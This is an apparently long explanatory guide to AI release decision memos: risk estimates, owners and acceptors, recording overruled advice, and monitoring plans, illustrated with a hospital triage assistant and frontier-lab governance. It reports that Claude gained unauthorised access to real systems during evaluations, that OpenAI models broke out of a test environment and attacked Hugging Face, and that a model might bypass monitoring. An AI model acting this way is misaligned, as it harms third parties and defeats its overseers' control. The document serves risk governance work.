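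Many of the factors also depend on the models not being good at hiding what they are doing. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic itself says many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were wrong. In February, Anthropic had similarly described its evidence about training, behaviour, abilities and safeguards as "load-bearing for most risk pathways". A reader therefore shouldn't count each reassuring claim as a separate reduction in risk.

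### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's label for misalignment risk stayed nearly the same for months, even when the company judged that the risk had increased. In a pilot report on the company's models as of summer 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The February rating was almost identical. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, still rated the risk "very low", but higher than before.

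In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Some of the incidents that year involved its own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes evaluations in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left it online, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had disclosed three such cases on 30 July.

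Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thought its detailed arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. That was cautious, but a single label can't show whether the best estimate had risen or only the uncertainty around it. The hospital's two figures, an estimate and an upper bound, show these separately. If the team had tested half as many messages and seen one miss, the estimate would still have been 0.13%, but the upper bound would have been 0.63% instead of 0.42%.

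Mowshowitz strongly disagrees that the arguments support "very low" and would be inclined to call the risk "medium". He doubts that ruling out eight pathways rules out everything else, because Anthropic designed its defences with those eight in mind, and an unexpected failure would by definition be different. He also points out that Anthropic found the hacking incidents only in a retrospective search prompted by events at OpenAI, which weakens its argument that it would notice serious misbehaviour. Anthropic has also since decided that its February rating for biological and chemical weapons should have been "low" rather than "very low".

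His objection to the labels themselves is the hardest to answer. Nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" or "medium", so he and Anthropic could choose different labels while expecting the same amount of harm. His own "medium" has the same problem. He still thinks near-term catastrophic harm is unlikely, and he praises Anthropic for disclosing a lot of information it could have kept private.

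### A survey of sixteen employees

The evidence for a risk rating can be weak even when the rating is right. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", based mainly on the claim that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from able to do all the work of AI research. Anthropic's automated tests could no longer establish this. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that the model matched an entry-level researcher, but it scored 0.613.

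Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought it met this threshold.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found serious problems with the survey, the most important being the answer options. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have had to give the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Fifteen such answers can't support the conclusion that the risk is very low.

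Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it worried that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no", and it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

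Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, which might have encouraged reassuring answers. The sample of 16 people was small. Even if Anthropic had chosen 15 employees at random and all had said "no", up to 18% of its staff could still have disagreed, by the same calculation as for the hospital's tests.

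METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. By contrast, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a document nearly identical to the February section on sabotage, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

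The review of automated research also identified a gap in the argument. AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. This gap became relevant in November, when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

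A memo writer can easily avoid most of the survey's faults. METR recommends wording the questions neutrally and letting people give any percentage, or at least offering an answer such as "less than 1%". The memo should also report the first answers alongside any revised ones, so the executive can see how many people changed their minds after a conversation.

### What people understand by "unlikely"

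People can misread probabilities that experts express in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 people to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities they were meant to convey. The estimates varied widely and were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions. They also varied with people's political views and their beliefs about climate change.

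Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, studied how more than 10,000 people in 24 countries interpreted the IPCC's probability words. Participants who saw the numerical range next to the word in each sentence came closer to the intended meaning than those who could consult a table of official definitions. A memo that states the number in its text is therefore clearer than one that relies on a definition in an appendix.

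People can greatly overestimate small risks that are described in words. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of Two Methods of Presenting Risk Information to Patients About the Side Effects of Medicines*, studied 120 people taking drugs to lower cholesterol. They described constipation, one of the side effects, either as "common" or as affecting 2.5% of patients. People who read "common" put the likelihood at 34% on average, against 8% for those who saw the number. For pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas, the average estimate was 18% among people who read "rare" and 2% among those who saw the true figure of 0.04%. Giving numbers made the error much smaller but didn't eliminate it.

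None of these participants was an executive reading a release memo, and experts who work together may come to share a vocabulary. But a memo often has readers from several professions. A clinician might call 32 missed emergencies a year "low" because the nurses miss 240, while a board member might be horrified by the same number.

Expressing probabilities in words also causes problems in Anthropic's formula. If "very unlikely" could mean anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the product could vary a thousandfold even if everyone agreed about the harm and the safeguards. Experts who can't agree on a number can still give a range and explain what they disagree about. "Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, with no test data" is a poor estimate, but it shows the executive how wide the uncertainty is and that no tests support the figures.

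### The trouble with risk matrices

Many organisations record risks in a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each square has a colour or a rating, such as green for low and red for high. The matrix is quick to fill in and fits dozens of risks on one page.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different risks end up in the same square. If the hospital's matrix had a single row for every likelihood below 1%, the model alone at 0.8% and the complete assistant at 0.13% would get the same rating. An executive could conclude that the symptom screen achieved nothing, although it prevents about 13 missed emergencies a month.

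A risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order. For example, a simple grid might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and rate a risk "low" if both are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both would be "low", with an expected harm of 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.14, while one with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 would be "medium", with an expected harm of only 0.065. Cox found that decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones when severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones common. Risks in real organisations often follow that pattern.

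Cox studied what matrices can represent. *How People Understand Risk Matrices, and How Matrix Design Can Improve Their Use* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised online experiments, with 2,699 participants, on how people use matrices. Matrices didn't always help people understand risks better than plain text did. People did better when the labels showed that the steps on the scale were unequal, for example that each row was ten times as likely as the one below.

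A well-labelled risk matrix is reasonable for sorting minor risks in an appendix. For a risk that could change the decision, the memo should state the team's estimate, since the team must already have one in mind to place the risk in the matrix.

### Overall residual risk

An assistant can stay within its limit for missed emergencies and still do too much harm in other ways. ISO 14971, the International Organization for Standardization's (2019) standard for managing medical device risks, addresses this kind of problem by requiring two judgements. The manufacturer first evaluates the residual risk from each hazard. Once it has put all the safeguards in place and checked them, it evaluates the *overall* residual risk by weighing all the remaining risks together against the benefits of the intended use. It must set the method and criteria in advance. If the overall risk is unacceptable, the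 manufacturer can add safeguards or change the device or its intended use. If the risk is acceptable, it must still tell users about significant residual risks.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act (2024) takes the same approach to high-risk AI systems. The provider must be able to judge that the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand, as the hospital did with its 0.5% limit. The Act's high-risk uses include emergency patient triage, so a European hospital would need to check whether an assistant like this one counts as high-risk. Article 9 doesn't set a numerical level of acceptable risk, so the provider still has to justify one.

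Adding up the individual risks is a good start. Suppose the assistant's advice about medicines seriously harmed 3 patients a year, and crowding from unnecessary referrals harmed another 3. With the 1.6 from missed emergencies, the total would be 7.6. Each figure might look tolerable on its own, but together they exceed the 6 serious harms that the board associated with its limit on missed emergencies.

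Adding risks into one total can also hide how safeguards shift harm from one place to another. A more sensitive symptom screen, for example, would miss fewer emergencies but cause more unnecessary referrals. Some harms, such as a leaked medical record and a heart attack, have no common unit, so someone has to judge whether the combination is acceptable and write down why.

In its February summary, Anthropic said the risk from each of its priority threats was low and concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". But several low risks can add up to a substantial one. If four independent catastrophes each had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be almost 4%.

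### What a good entry contains

An entry for one risk needs six fields. The hospital's for missed emergencies might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.13% of emergency conversations, or about 2.7 misses a month and 1.6 serious harms a year |
| Range | Up to 0.42% at 95% confidence, or 8.4 misses a month and about 5 serious harms a year |
| Evidence | 2 misses in 1,500 test emergencies, with the model and the symptom screen running together |
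| Assumptions | Patients write much like the test messages; there are 2,000 emergencies a month; 1 miss in 20 causes serious harm |
| Surfaces covered | Typed messages, in the languages the team tested |
| Not examined | Long conversations in which the symptom comes up late; deliberate changes to the assistant's instructions |

The evidence field should record who checked the evidence and how much they saw. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. For METR's November review of automated research, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. Both are outside reviews, but reviewers with more data are better able to find something the company left out.

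Each assumption is more useful when listed with a sign that would show it to be false. In February, Anthropic listed several such signs for its sabotage argument. One assumption was that models improve gradually, which Anthropic would doubt if a new model had at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last. The hospital would have a similar warning if a sample of real messages looked quite different from the test set.

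A *surface* is any route through which people or other software use a system. A safeguard that works on one surface may be missing from another. In February, Anthropic's automatic monitoring of its coding tool covered at least 10% of prompts from most internal users. It missed some internal uses and all use by outside customers, and nobody had tested the monitoring system from end to end. Anthropic disclosed these limits. Without that disclosure, a reader could easily have taken "we monitor our models" to mean every model on every surface.

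The last field is the easiest to leave blank. When Anthropic looked for the hacking incidents in July, it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic later explained that this search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR and which included a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A team can't list a gap it doesn't know about, but it can record how it chose what to search and whether anyone has checked that the search finds everything it should.

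## Who owns the mitigation and who accepts the risk

The network's estimate of 2.7 missed emergencies a month holds only while the symptom screen works. If the screen failed and nobody noticed, the model alone would miss about 16 a month, over the limit of ten. The memo therefore has to name one person to keep the screen working and another to accept the risk of the remaining misses on the network's behalf.

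A *mitigation owner* is the named person who must keep a mitigation working and has the means to do so. A *risk acceptor* is the named person with authority to accept the residual risk for the organisation. At the hospital, the acceptor is the executive who signs the memo. She accepts the risk on the network's behalf, but this does not mean that patients have consented to it.

Other people work on the memo and the assistant without owning the mitigation or accepting the risk. The author is responsible for the memo's accuracy, and the reviewers are responsible for the quality of their criticism. An engineer may restart the screen at three in the morning, but the mitigation's owner has to make sure an engineer is on call.

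The same person shouldn't own a mitigation and accept the risk that remains. If a message screen began to miss more messages, a person with both roles could either repair it or decide that the extra misses were tolerable, and deciding is much less work.

### What an owner needs

An organisation can name owners in a decision memo without changing how it runs. Each owner should be an individual rather than a committee, so that someone can be reached by phone at night. That person needs authority, money, information and a successor.

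Suppose the screen breaks on a Friday evening and the owner can't reach an executive until Monday morning. About 165 emergency patients would write to the assistant in that time, and the model alone would miss one or two of them. The owner should be able to act without permission, and her authority has to include restricting the system as well as stopping it. If she stopped it, the nurses who took over would miss 1% of emergencies, slightly more than the model does by itself. She would probably do better to have nurses check the assistant's drafts.

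Someone has to pay nurses to check drafts over a weekend. Frontier developers face the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's newer monitoring needs 20% more computing, which a project leader in a hurry would be tempted to save. Constantin reported that OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so project leaders can no longer choose to skip it.

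Alerts and complaints should reach the owner directly. If they pass through the team that launched the assistant, she will hear about failures only when that team chooses to report them. She also needs a deputy who already has the passwords and knows how to use them.

A simple check is to have every owner sign her own line of the memo. If an owner refuses because she has no budget, the executive learns before the launch that the mitigation is unfunded.

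### Matching the signature to the risk

Older regimes require more senior people to accept larger risks. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety (2012), engineers sort each hazard by severity and probability into four levels of risk. Department rules set who may accept the risk at each level, and that person must do so before the equipment exposes anyone to it. For the two highest levels, a representative of the equipment's users must also formally agree. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases approval on the four impact levels of its Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

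| Regime | Level | Who accepts the risk or approves the system |
|---|---|---|
| US defence | High | The top acquisition executive of the military service or agency |
| US defence | Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees several programmes |
| US defence | Medium or low | The program manager |
| Canada | 4 | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |
| Canada | 3 | The deputy head, the department's top civil servant |
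| Canada | 1 or 2 | No special approval |

In US federal computer security, NIST's SP 800-37 gives the decision to accept risk to an *authorising official*, who usually controls the system's budget or runs the work that the system supports. Giving the decision to someone who controls the budget is sensible because they can pay to reduce a risk they find too high.

Unlike the Canadian approval levels, the American defence levels depend on the risk that remains, so a more optimistic estimate can let a lower-ranking person sign. In the standard's sample figures, a hazard that could kill someone counts as serious if its probability is two in a million over the life of the item, but as medium if it is below one in a million. A small change in a very uncertain number can therefore move the decision to the program manager, who has a schedule to meet.

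In Canada, good safeguards reduce the impact score by only 15%, so a team can do little to move approval to someone more junior. Senior people therefore spend time on some systems that are already well protected, but this seems worthwhile. The hospital could choose who accepts the risk based on how bad the harm could be without safeguards, then let that person judge the residual risk.

If an organisation uses residual risk to choose who accepts it, it has to decide whether to use the estimate or its upper bound. Suppose the network let department heads accept up to four serious harms a year. A department head could accept the risk of missed emergencies based on the estimate of 1.6 a year, but not based on the upper bound, which corresponds to about 5. The upper bound is the safer choice because less testing makes it higher, so a team that tests less has to go to someone more senior.

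A team could also divide the risk. In the earlier example, missed emergencies would cause 1.6 serious harms a year, bad advice about medicines would cause 3, and crowding in the emergency department would cause 3. A department head could accept each risk separately, although together they come to 7.6 serious harms a year. The seniority of the person who accepts the risk should therefore depend on the total.

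### Who decides at the AI companies

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only recommends, and the chief executive or a designee decides. If a severe risk develops quickly, the *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI ask the group to process a report urgently, while the group's chair and the company's leaders coordinate an immediate response.

The leaders who accept the risk must also provide the resources for safeguards, so they have the means to reduce it, as in federal security. But at OpenAI they also appoint the advisers, so most of the independent pressure has to come from the board. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. For the EU, OpenAI gives oversight of severe risks to the directors of its Irish subsidiary.

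At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to release a model. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, reviews major contracts against it, oversees resources for implementing it, and receives reports of possible breaches. Someone with these duties will know the policy very well, but may have to judge a release under their own reading of a rule they proposed. Anthropic limits this problem by having the board approve policy changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and by commissioning an outside check of its procedures about once a year. The policy's governance rules don't cover what happens if the two decision-makers disagree. A memo with two acceptors should settle this in advance, preferably by treating disagreement as a refusal.

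The board and the trust must also approve any report in which marginal risk plays a major role. The trust is more independent than OpenAI's advisory group. In July it chose its own newest member, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Anthropic (2026) stressed in its announcement that trustees hold no equity in the company. The rule is weak if the executives judge whether the role of marginal risk is "major", because they then also decide whether they need anyone else's approval. A hospital with a similar rule should let the reviewers decide this.

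The person responsible for accepting a risk can also refuse it, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recently did. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that he wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Anthropic's policy says little about such a step except that the company would strongly consider pausing even in cases its formal commitments don't cover. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as the latest. If a pause depends on an executive's judgement, the executive can also decide to end it, so a memo that records such a pause should name the person who may lift it and the conditions for doing so.

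In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, Google DeepMind gave the release decision to a group instead of an individual. Once a model reached one of the company's critical capability levels, general release had to wait until the appropriate governance body found the safety case adequate. Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, could approve the company's response when tests gave early warning of such a level. A council can know more than any one executive, but each member can later say that the others carried the vote, so a hospital that decides by committee should still have the chair sign by name.

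The EU's code of practice separates these jobs more carefully than any of the companies' published rules. A developer meets its standard by dividing responsibility for severe risks into four parts, as far as suits the risks its models pose:

- A board committee or similar body oversees the risks.
- Executives who run activities such as research or product development own the risks those activities create.
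- Another executive supports and monitors the risk work, and may not also run research or product development.
- Internal audit, or someone in a similar position, checks that the whole arrangement works.

The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code thus allows a head of research to own the risks her models create, because she can do the most about them, but requires at least one other executive to monitor them too.

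### When ownership comes under strain

Suppose the owner of the symptom screen resigns, and the network takes two months to replace her. The screen may still work, but nobody is checking that it does. The memo can require the network to treat any mitigation that has had no owner for, say, five working days as if it had stopped working. The calculated residual risk then exceeds the limit and the network has to restrict the assistant, which gives a busy manager a strong reason to appoint a deputy.

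The person who accepted the risk may also leave. Under SP 800-37, a new authorising official reviews the existing evidence and signs a new decision if she is willing to accept the documented risk. The hospital should do the same. Otherwise the only person who accepted the risk will have left, and her successor will never have agreed to it.

An owner's position is harder if she reports to the person who wants the launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and an executive in charge of both research and safety teams was to take over the role (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). Combining the jobs has some advantages, since researchers may listen more to the person who runs their projects, and she can deal with safety problems before they become harder to fix. But when a launch date and a safeguard conflict,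 she can settle the conflict without anyone else learning of it. The EU's code would let such an executive own the risks only if another executive monitored them.

Few hospitals can redraw their management structure for one AI assistant, but a hospital can still let the mitigation's owner report problems to someone outside her line of management, and require that person's agreement before anyone removes her from the job. Similarly, Anthropic's staff can send reports of policy breaches to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a board member also receives any complaint about the officer. An organization can also design some controls so that its boss can't override them. For developers whose models can automate research, Anthropic recommends measures that restrict everyone's ability, including the chief executive's, to get around the rules on internal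 use.

Sometimes nobody in the organisation can repair the mitigation. If the hospital network builds its assistant on Astra, OpenAI controls how the model responds to a patient who mentions chest pain. One of the network's employees can still own the job of managing its dependence on the model. She would need a contract that gives her notice of changes, the right to stay on the old version while her team reruns the 1,500 test messages, and a fallback if the new version does worse. If the supplier refuses all of this, the memo shouldn't count the model's good behaviour as a mitigation that the network controls. The symptom screen then becomes more valuable, provided it doesn't run on the same supplier's model.

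### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Reorganisations can remove an owner without anyone resigning. In October 2023, OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. That December, the company's first framework made the team and a new Safety Advisory Group responsible for overseeing safety measures and decisions, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI rules.

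In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams took over its responsibilities, with separate owners for biological risk and cybersecurity. The company described the change as streamlining ahead of its public share offering. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but Constantin, writing about the report, argued that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

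OpenAI disputed this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI had not previously named the executive they reported to. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

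The two sides agree that senior staff own the risks by subject. They disagree about whether a team still exists above them, and nobody outside the company can settle that from an organisation chart. For a release decision, it matters more who owns the risks that cross subjects. In an example from OpenAI's framework, a model that is skilled at hacking and can work alone for long periods might bypass the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. The cybersecurity lead and the monitoring staff might each see this as the other's problem.

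According to OpenAI, Jain is responsible for noticing such gaps. That could work well, and specialists may be better owners than a general team was. But if the change left any doubt about who did what, it came at a bad time, because OpenAI was weeks away from releasing Astra, its first Critical model.

The hospital can avoid this kind of doubt by listing every mitigation with its old and new owner before a reorganisation takes effect. Each new owner signs the list, and the person accepting the risk reviews any mitigation without a named owner. The list needs people's names as well as job titles. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026, for example, gives a "Head of Preparedness" the right to propose changes to the framework, but a reader in August would have had to ask who, if anyone, held that job.

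### One name, or a scapegoat

The case for a single owner is that safeguards usually fail gradually, so someone has to check for the decline. A symptom screen, for example, may catch a little less each week as patients start using new words for their symptoms and someone adjusts a setting to reduce false alarms. If five people share the job of checking, each can reasonably assume that another has done it.

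Naming an owner also makes that person easy to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how responsibility for the failures of automated systems can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over them. The operator protects the system's reputation in the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver. At the hospital, a senior nurse who owns the queue of flagged messages might ask twice for a second nurse at night and get no reply and no extra staff. If a patient with a stroke then waited three hours one night, the investigation could look only at her, because the memo names her as the queue's owner.

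Fear of blame can make things worse before anything goes wrong, because it gives an owner a reason to describe a bad month as a blip.

The nurse arguably never owned the queue, because she lacked the staff and authority to keep it working. A memo should therefore record what each owner asked for and who refused it. When the executive refuses the request for a second nurse, the executive accepts the extra risk, and the memo should list that risk next to the executive's name. Holding the nurse responsible would be fair if she had enough staff and the authority to restrict the assistant but ignored the queue.

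This doesn't fully answer the objection. Powerful people can grant authority on paper and then penalize people for using it, and an investigator may never find out. But removing the names would mainly protect the executive. It wouldn't protect the nurse, since investigators would still look for whoever was on duty. The network should keep the names and have someone other than the owner count the failures, so that her fear of blame can't affect the figures.

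### Recording an overruled recommendation

The person who accepts the risk must be free to reject advice, or the advisers would be making the decision. The record should show what advice that person rejected and why. OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning, and publishes its own reasons for major deployments. Employees may also request a summary of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. But OpenAI's framework doesn't specifically require leaders to record why they overruled the group, so a published justification could omit the disagreement.

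Suppose a clinician who reviews the hospital's memo wants to delay night-time use, and the executive disagrees. The entry might read:

In an example memo, the reviewer writes, "Do not run the assistant at night until two nurses cover the flagged messages. With one nurse, a single sick call leaves nobody to read them." The decision-maker overruled this ten days before launch. She accepts the reviewer's facts but believes a new safeguard closes the gap. If no nurse opens a flagged message within ten minutes, the assistant will now send the patient to urgent care automatically. She would consider herself wrong if any patient in the night-time trial waited longer than ten minutes for either a nurse or the referral. The reviewer responds that the automatic referral helps but hasn't been tested with a full queue, and still recommends a delay. The board was sent the recommendation, the decision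 and the reviewer's response eight days before launch.

The executive accepts the reviewer's facts and disputes only the remedy. If she disputed the facts, she would have to write down her own estimate and the evidence for it. She couldn't reject the 0.5% limit, because the board set it. Since she has to state which point she disputes, she can't give a vague reason such as "on balance, the benefits outweigh the concerns", which could be used to dismiss any objection.

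The reviewer replies last because the executive may have answered a weaker objection than the one the reviewer raised. The board hears about the disagreement before the launch because its power to reverse a decision is much less useful once patients are using the assistant. A quarterly list would be enough for minor disagreements, but advice to delay or refuse a release should always reach the board in time for it to act.

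Anthropic shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for executives to omit an inconvenient finding unnoticed. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, and it publishes a separate policy against retaliation.

People use procedures for raising objections only if they think it is safe to. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company had fired them from their jobs in safety and alignment the week before. They said that staff had previously been able to disagree openly, but that the way OpenAI handled and discussed the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side's account, and the three acknowledged that other versions were circulating. Whichever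 version is right, employees who can't tell why colleagues lost their jobs may keep their objections to themselves.

If a memo's dissent section is empty, the executive can't assume that everyone agrees. The hospital's memo should list the people the author asked for objections, including the night nurses, and give each of them a way to reach a board member without going through the executive who will sign it.

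## What a monitoring plan has to specify

Once patients are using the assistant, the executive who signed the release decision memo needs a way to find out if the memo was wrong. A *monitoring plan* is a set of signals, each of which shows whether one assumption in the memo still holds. Each signal has a *trigger*, a value or event chosen in advance that requires a named person to take a specified action.

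A monitoring plan has to specify in advance which figures would undermine the case for release. Organisations often assume that logs, dashboards and an incident response team amount to a plan. They need all three, but logs give no warning unless someone reads them, dashboards leave staff to decide each day whether a figure is bad enough to act on, and incident response starts only after someone has noticed a harm.

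Engineers who work on driverless cars call this kind of signal a *safety performance indicator*. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, the indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and the result supports or undermines one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. However, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) notes that a claim can also be false when the measurement stays within the threshold.

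For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying the assumption behind each monitored condition, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible. The hospital should also record each signal's source, its coverage (the share of failures it can reveal) and its delay (the time before those failures show up).

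### What official guidance offers

*Article 72* of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Some of this data may come from the organisations using the systems. Each system's monitoring plan is part of its technical documentation. The article sets no triggers, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template.

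NIST held three workshops on the subject in 2025, with more than 250 participants. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the results with a review of 87 papers and sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, its infrastructure, its interactions with people, security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects. The list helps teams find gaps. For example, the hospital's team would think of missed emergencies first, and might forget to check whether nurses open flagged messages more slowly after months of false alarms. But participants also wanted standards, baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would prompt action, and one found it unclear what the plan was once somebody detected an anomaly.

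The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) has published a template that does connect findings to actions. The example in NTIA's *Appendix* concerns AI models that help people make weapons. It has two indicators, the expertise a person would still need and how easily they could get the materials, with four levels each. A grid lists possible responses to every combination, such as restricting access to certain models or materials. NTIA meant this only as an illustration. Most squares offer a choice of responses, and an agency may decline to recommend them. The hospital could borrow the grid but would have to put one definite action in each square.

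The British government's model is closer to what a hospital needs. In *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), CDDO asks services to set two thresholds before launch. Below the lower threshold the service must pause, between the two the team must fix the problem, and above the upper threshold the service may run. For the highest-risk systems, the default minimum accuracy is 95%. An assistant that just reached 95% on emergency messages would miss 100 patients a month, ten times the hospital's limit, so the hospital would have to set stricter figures, which CDDO allows.

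AI developers describe their monitoring in general terms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically screen conversations with fast automatic filters, examine flagged ones more thoroughly, and periodically review stored records for problems the filters missed. OpenAI's description also includes reports from employees, users, regulators and the press. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only 23% for monitoring whether its safeguards still met their thresholds. The developer had written that it might update its safeguards if monitoring showed this was necessary, and the reviewers wanted to know what would count as necessary.

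Medicine has little experience yet with monitoring AI after release. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found 18 relevant empirical studies, few of them about monitoring in live use. Monitoring was easier to act on when hospitals had linked it to a way of correcting the problem. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* leaves the question of which measurements should trigger action to future research, so the hospital has to work out its own triggers.

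### Why a random sample finds so little

If a clinician read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a month, the sample would contain too few emergencies to show reliably whether the assistant was within the limit. Only 1% of conversations are emergencies, so the clinician would see about ten. If the assistant missed 0.5% of emergencies, which is the limit, the clinician would find on average 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 missed cases a month, or one every 20 months. Even if it missed 1%, there would be a 30% chance of finding none in a year.

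If missed cases occurred at the threshold rate, staff would have to read 100,000 conversations a month, half of the total, to find five on average. A random sample is still useful for finding common faults. If 2% of replies were confusing, the clinician would see about 20 of them every month.

Another AI model could read everything instead. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging AI's predictions, so that people can investigate the disagreements. The review warns that these substitute labels can be wrong. At the hospital, a model that wrongly flagged 1% of routine conversations would produce 1,980 false flags a month, and staff would have to find ten or so real misses among them. The model might also overlook the same vague messages that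 the assistant did.

### Following patients to the emergency department

The network does better by starting with patients who turned out to be ill. Each day, a program lists every patient whom the assistant did not send to urgent care but who reached an emergency department within three days of writing to it. A clinician reads each conversation and decides whether the patient had described emergency symptoms. The network assumes this check finds half of the misses. The remaining missed patients go to hospitals outside the network, or recover or die at home.

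Hospitals already use similar searches, called electronic triggers, to find diagnostic errors that would otherwise go unreported. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* gives the example of unexpected return visits to an emergency department.

Reviewing the search results takes work. *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* reports three such searches of records from five children's emergency departments, which returned 2,937 matches. Clinicians dismissed 95% without a detailed review, studied the other 151, and found a missed opportunity for diagnosis in 76, or 2.6% of all matches. At that rate, the hospital's staff would have to look at about 190 matching records to find five misses.

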